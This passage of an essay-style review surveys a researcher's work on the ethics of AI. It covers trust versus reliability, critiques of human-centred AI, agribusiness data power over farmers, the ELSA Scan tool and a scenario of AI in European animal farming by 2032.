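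The replacement term, "reliable AI", has a problem too, because it means little until someone specifies the task. Reliability means doing a particular job well, and Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* that people use large language models far beyond the purpose they were trained for. They also imagine an insurer that raises premiums using an AI system's estimate of each customer's future illnesses. Even if independent agencies had certified the system, customers would have reason to distrust it, since the insurer profits from overestimating the risks. The example supports Ryan's demand for trustworthy organisations because it shows why reliable technology isn't enough.

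Misplaced trust is probably a bigger danger now than when he wrote. Unlike narrow systems for detecting fraud or predicting crop yields, a chatbot can tell a lonely user that it cares. Everett and colleagues note that people judge AI on whether it seems sincere as well as on how well it performs, and that sincerity matters more with chatbots, which have a reputation for "lying" when they produce falsehoods.

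### Human-centred AI

Ryan's critique of human-centred AI appeared online in 2024 and in print in 2025. He examined 20 texts on the approach, whose advocates think developers care too much about technical progress and should put human needs at the centre. He interpreted the texts using *The Order of Things*, in which the French philosopher Michel Foucault argued that "man" is a recent invention. Foucault meant the idea of the human as both the one who studies and the thing studied, rather than the species. This idea took hold around 1800 and may one day disappear.

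If the idea of the human changes, it can't give AI development a fixed centre. Many advocates of human-centred AI also want to combine human and machine intelligence, which would change that idea further. Ryan fears that people who can't or won't combine with AI would be valued less, much as earlier definitions of the human excluded people. He also doubts that history is a steady progression with AI as its next step.

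His other objections vary in strength. He calls "machine-centred AI" a straw man because nobody claims to support it, but a company can neglect its users without subscribing to any theory. He also finds it inconsistent to blame biased AI on humans and then ask for more human control. The two are consistent, because one person can catch another's mistakes, as when checking spelling. His point about the source of the bias is stronger. He traces it to the urge to sort people into ever finer categories, and more supervision won't help much if the supervisors never question those categories. He is also persuasive about "human-washing", his word for companies adopting the label because it sounds ethical and demands very little of them.

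Ryan only outlines an alternative. He wants people to question how AI classifies them, to study technologies that governments have banned or restricted, and to consider other species and the planet as well as humans. This last point is at least a change of emphasis from his thesis, where he traced nature's value back to human beings. He acknowledges that Foucault gives little guidance on what to do next.

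*A Plea for (In)Human-centred AI* (2024) is more constructive and draws on another French philosopher, Jean-François Lyotard. It criticises the usual talk of human-centred AI but keeps the term, and proposes a broader view of the human that includes vulnerability and the capacity for novelty. It connects these to whether others give people recognition and take what they know seriously. A regulator who wants to protect people from AI needs some description of what they can lose, and vulnerability is a sensible place to start, though Ryan could object that any description of the human will leave someone out.

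## What has he found and argued about AI in farming?

Ryan asks whether the organisations behind AI deserve trust, rather than the AI itself. He was already studying one in 2018, when he interviewed staff at a large agribusiness for SHERPA. His later work on farming moved from who controls a farm's data to how much a developer can do about AI's wider effects, and then to farm animals.

### An agribusiness and its free software

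The company, an unnamed multinational, had built software that farmers could use for free. The software combined weather data with the farmer's records and the company's knowledge of crops. A farmer could photograph a diseased leaf for a diagnosis, get a forecast of the crop's growth or check the farm's effect on the environment. The company's advisers had a separate application that helped them recommend products.

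All three people Ryan interviewed for *Agricultural SIS and Ethics* (2019) said that farmers owned their data and could take them to another supplier. Ryan contrasts this with the practice of many competitors. But he interviewed no farmers, and the other large companies he approached either didn't reply or withdrew without explanation, so the one that took part may well have had the best policy. Ownership also protects farmers less than it seems to because, as Ryan notes, a company can acknowledge it and still keep a royalty-free licence to use the data.

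He couldn't establish who would be responsible if the software's advice damaged a farm. One interviewee said of a weeding robot the company was also developing that staff would notice a mistake within a day or two, and that the harm the robot could do in a day was "nearly negligible". Ryan recommends that companies settle responsibility in their terms of service and make sure farmers understand what they are agreeing to. He also wants companies to explain what data they will need and whether farmers will have to pay later. The company hoped to charge eventually, and by then a farmer with years of records in the system would find it harder to leave.

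The staff didn't expect the software to replace agronomists, the experts who advise farmers on crops. Any agronomist could identify a banana leaf, but their system couldn't unless someone had trained it on banana leaves. Ryan was less sure, because free advice reduces what farmers need to spend on consultants and the technology might improve. A general-purpose model can now recognise a banana leaf in an ordinary photograph, which supports Ryan's doubt more than the staff's view.

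### Who has power over the farmer?

Ryan's best-developed argument about farming is in *Agricultural Big Data Analytics and the Ethics of Power* (Ryan, 2019), published in a 2020 journal issue. The paper is about companies such as Monsanto and John Deere, which made their money from seed or machinery and later began selling advice too. They put sensors on a farm and its tractors, compare the readings with data from other farms, and tell the farmer what to plant and when.

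American farm groups and companies agreed in 2014 that the farmer owns the data from the farm and the company owns the advice it derives from that data. But some contracts forbid farmers to share the advice, so they can't take it to a competitor for a second opinion. Most farmers also lack the skills to do much with the raw data themselves.

To analyse this relationship, Ryan uses five kinds of power that the philosopher Philip Brey had distinguished.

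| Kind of power | How one party gets another to act | Ryan's example |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | By hiding what it is doing, or why | A company uses a farm's data to buy the land cheaply |
| Seduction | By offering a reward | Farmers accept monitoring and limits on access to their own machinery in return for better advice |
| Leadership | Through its authority or by persuasion | Farmers sign data agreements they don't understand because they defer to the company's expertise |
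| Coercion | By threatening a penalty | Farmers stay with a company for fear of losing the service or facing legal action |
| Force | By removing any real choice | A company works out what a farmer can afford and raises its prices to match |

Ryan says his examples demonstrate that companies are using farm data to exercise power. For seduction and coercion, he cites contract terms. John Deere prohibited farmers from tampering with their own machines, and Monsanto and Pioneer limited data services to farmers who bought their seed. For manipulation and force, he mostly describes what companies could do. He acknowledges that buying farms isn't their main business, and he gives no case in which a company used a customer's data to get land cheaply. Force is also hard to separate from coercion, because a farmer who pays more out of fear of losing the seed supply is responding to a threat.

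Ryan's evidence for leadership is a 2016 American Farm Bureau Federation survey of 400 farmers. Of these, 55% didn't know whether they owned their data and 54% were unsure whether the company could share it, but 77% worried about who could see it. Ryan infers that farmers hand over data because they accept the company's authority. But the survey doesn't show why they signed. Some may have skipped the terms, as people do with most software.

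The staff he had interviewed for SHERPA were more hopeful about what AI could do for farmers. One of them said the pressure on farmers came instead from supermarkets and food producers, which demand cheaper produce and leave farmers little room to bargain. On this view, better software helps farmers by raising yields and cutting the cost of advice, and it gives farmers in poor countries advice they could never have afforded. Both accounts can be true of the same farm, because a farmer may earn more with the software and still be unable to leave the company that supplies it. Neither the interviews nor Ryan's paper measured what farmers gained or lost.

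Ryan presents the paper as groundwork and recommends nothing. Carbonell (2016), in *The ethics of big data in big agriculture*, had the same concern about agribusiness and proposed open data and publicly funded tools to compete with the companies' own. Ryan mentions non-profit, open-source providers only in a footnote, where he says there are few of them and their technology is far behind. That seems to be an argument for funding such providers.

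### Problems beyond the developer's reach

At Wageningen, Ryan did most of his research on farming with colleagues. In 2022 he published a research agenda on the ethics of farm robots with Simone van der Burg and Marc-Jeroen Bogaardt. He then turned to problems that no single robot or program causes.

For *AI through the looking glass* (2025), Ryan, Nina de Roo, Hao Wang, Vincent Blok and Can Atik studied how 32 professionals working on AI saw its structural challenges in the agri-food sector. They use the term for injustices and inequalities that go beyond what any individual directly intends or controls. For example, a programmer can make a milking robot's advice easier to understand, but can't stop small farms from closing when only large ones can afford the robot.

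Ryan and his co-authors conclude that ethics guidelines are useful but focus too much on designers, their responsibilities and the skills they need. Many structural challenges are beyond designers' control, and guidelines written for designers may not cover them. Ryan and his co-authors propose a remedy that works at several levels, addresses several sides of a problem at once and draws on different disciplines. It also includes what they call polycentric governance, in which several bodies share decisions and no single one is in charge. They want government, industry, researchers and civil society, known together as the quadruple helix, to take part.

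The study is evidence of how these professionals see the problem. People who work on AI have some reason to regard its worst effects as beyond their control, and the companies that employ them can do more than an individual designer can. John Deere chose to restrict repairs, and Monsanto chose to tie its advice to its seed. Calling decisions like these "structural" could excuse companies, much as Ryan fears the term "trustworthy AI" does.

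Wageningen's entry for *AI through the looking glass* links the study to two projects. Blok and Rachel Ankeny lead one, a laboratory on AI for sustainable food systems that started in 2022. Mireille van Hilten leads the other, a project at Ryan's institute that runs until the end of 2026 and has *betrouwbare AI* in its Dutch title. *Betrouwbaar* means both "reliable" and "trustworthy", so the title cannot easily express the distinction Ryan insists on in English.

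### The ELSA Scan

Van Hilten also led the work on the ELSA Scan, a tool that helps developers find the ethical, legal and social aspects (ELSA) of an AI system for farming or food. Van Hilten, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical, Legal and Social Aspects (ELSA) for AI*, argue that general guidelines aren't enough for this sector because they rarely cover matters such as animal welfare.

They first searched the literature, found 79 articles and kept the 11 that dealt with the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI in European farming or food. From these and an existing list of AI principles, they drew up 23 aspects, including privacy, liability, animal welfare and the industrialisation of farming. Two of the 11 articles were Ryan's own, and the paper cites one of them for a large share of the aspects, so the list partly reflects what he already considered important.

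The team then compared the 23 aspects with the requirements for trustworthy AI from the European Commission's expert group, found that nine lacked adequate questions, and wrote a question for each of the 23. It left trust off the list because, following the expert group, it treated trust as a value that underlies all the others. Ryan had argued against this view elsewhere.

A developer who uses the Scan goes through these steps:

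1. The developer fills in an online survey of 15 questions about what the system does, how far its development has got, who owns the data and who is legally responsible for it.
2. An ELSA expert reads the answers and prepares an interview.
3. The expert asks ten open questions. The first is which ethical, legal and social aspects come to the developer's mind, so that the later questions don't influence the answer. The others cover topics such as fairness, jobs, liability and how much control people keep.
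4. The expert writes up the issues, refers the developer to relevant laws and makes recommendations.

The team tried out an early version in two workshops, one on a weeding robot already on the market and one on a planned system for advising dairy farmers on mastitis, an udder infection. Each lasted two and a half hours and used nine questions. The discussion of mastitis led to the idea that the system could also advise farmers when not to give antibiotics, which the developer took as a suggested improvement. The organisers' question about trade-offs between profit and animal welfare failed, as the answer they got was about liability.

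Specialists in ethics, law and social science then reviewed the questions. One question was how developers would prevent advice that raised profits but harmed the animals, and the reviewers considered it leading. In the final version, the question is how the technology "prioritizes" the welfare of animals, plants and the environment alongside profit. This wording is also leading, but in the developer's favour, because it assumes that the technology does prioritize their welfare.

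The workshops tested group discussion of some early questions, but the finished Scan is a survey followed by an interview with the developer. No farmer attended the workshop on the weeding robot. Van Hilten and her co-authors report no trial of the finished version, though they say several Dutch and European projects had begun to use it. They therefore have little evidence for expecting the Scan to work throughout the agri-food sector.

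They also admit that an interview with a developer won't reveal everything, and they reserve several topics for wider discussions, including bias, power asymmetries and effects on gender, class and race. This is consistent with the interview study, but a company can therefore complete the Scan without answering a direct question about the power Ryan described in 2019. Ryan has also worked separately with Kelly Rijswijk on gender and AI in agri-food.

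### Animal farming in 2032

In *Artificial intelligence and animal farming*, Ryan and Blok (2026) imagine a report written in 2032 that looks back on ten years of AI on European farms. They use SHERPA's policy scenario method, which Ryan also used for his forecast about self-driving cars, but add a survey before the workshop to leave more time for discussion. They also no longer aim for consensus, because they think disagreements make a scenario less one-sided.

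Ryan and Blok drew up a list of 49 people in the Netherlands who worked on AI and animal farming. Fourteen took part: six academics, four from government, two from civil society and two from industry. The participants sorted possible drivers and barriers by likelihood and impact. They then debated opposing statements by choosing a side of the room to stand on, moving nearer the front if they felt strongly. Ryan and Blok sent the draft to these 14 and to another 14 experts, but only six commented. They therefore presented it to 64 people at four events instead of sending it to more than 100, as the method prescribes.

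In the scenario, farmers adopt AI mainly because they are short of workers and under pressure to produce more cheaply. Government support, emissions rules and animal welfare campaigners also contribute. Large dairy farms benefit most, since sensors are good at detecting disease in cows and the savings justify the cost. Small-scale farmers see less reason to invest. Many farmers doubt the AI's advice, find the systems hard to learn or don't know who controls their data. Technical obstacles include working out which animal in a noisy barn made a particular sound.

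Six of the 11 survey respondents said farmers had too little to gain from AI, more than named any other barrier. But all three workshop groups thought this was unlikely to remain a problem by 2032. They may be right to expect prices to fall, or they may be too optimistic because they work on the technology.

The scenario's main political event is a fictional 2029 law that requires every European slaughterhouse to monitor animals' distress. Two of the three groups rated compulsory AI checks in general as unlikely, but participants thought they were a strong possibility in slaughterhouses because some already use the technology. In the scenario, ChatGPT 7 also arrives in 2030 and can talk with farmers and see what they show it, which chatbots could already do in 2024.

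The imagined results for the animals are mixed. Cameras and microphones detect lameness, coughing and tail-biting early, and animals suffer less in transport and at slaughter. But critics object that slaughter is only one part of an animal's life and that the industry uses these improvements to make itself look better than it is. Some welfare organisations work with the industry anyway, because they don't expect animal farming to end soon. The participants split evenly on whether AI would help or harm farm animals overall, but only one held a firm opinion, and that person expected harm.

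The participants were more positive about AI's effect on farmers. Ten of the 14 chose the statement that AI would benefit farmers, and the other four weren't confident in their choice. The statement combined higher income, easier work, better care for animals and more ethical farming, so nobody could agree with one part and reject another. The scenario presents this vote as "a recent survey of farmers" who adopted AI between 2025 and 2030, most of whom say it improved their lives. Ryan and Blok hadn't managed to include any farmers. A footnote explains where the result came from, but a policymaker who skips it will mistake the opinion of other experts for that of farmers.

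The passages about how farmers' work might change are more convincing, and they draw on existing research. Farmers can watch their herds from the living room, so they have less reason to go out to the barn in bad weather. Some miss the animals and feel that the job has lost its purpose. Vets worry that farmers will follow the software without consulting them. These drawbacks are plausible even for a farmer whose income rises, though we can't tell from the scenario how common they will be.

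Ryan and Blok make five recommendations to policymakers:

- **Education:** teach people in the sector how AI works and where its limits are.
- **Ethics:** develop guidelines with farmers, companies, researchers and the public, perhaps with an advisory board at EU level.
- **Science policy:** be realistic about AI, and don't pay for costly systems where conventional technology would do.
- **Public safety:** protect society from harm caused by AI, and steer its use towards sustainable and socially desirable ends.
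- **Data:** make clear to farmers how and with whom they can share data, and ensure that they benefit from it.

The advice on public safety is too general for a ministry to act on. The advice on science policy is more useful, particularly alongside a reminder from one of the people consulted that animals need a good barn with enough space before they need AI. The recommendation on data revisits the problem Ryan identified in 2019. It gives farmers a stronger claim to a share of the benefits, since their data train systems they may later have to buy.
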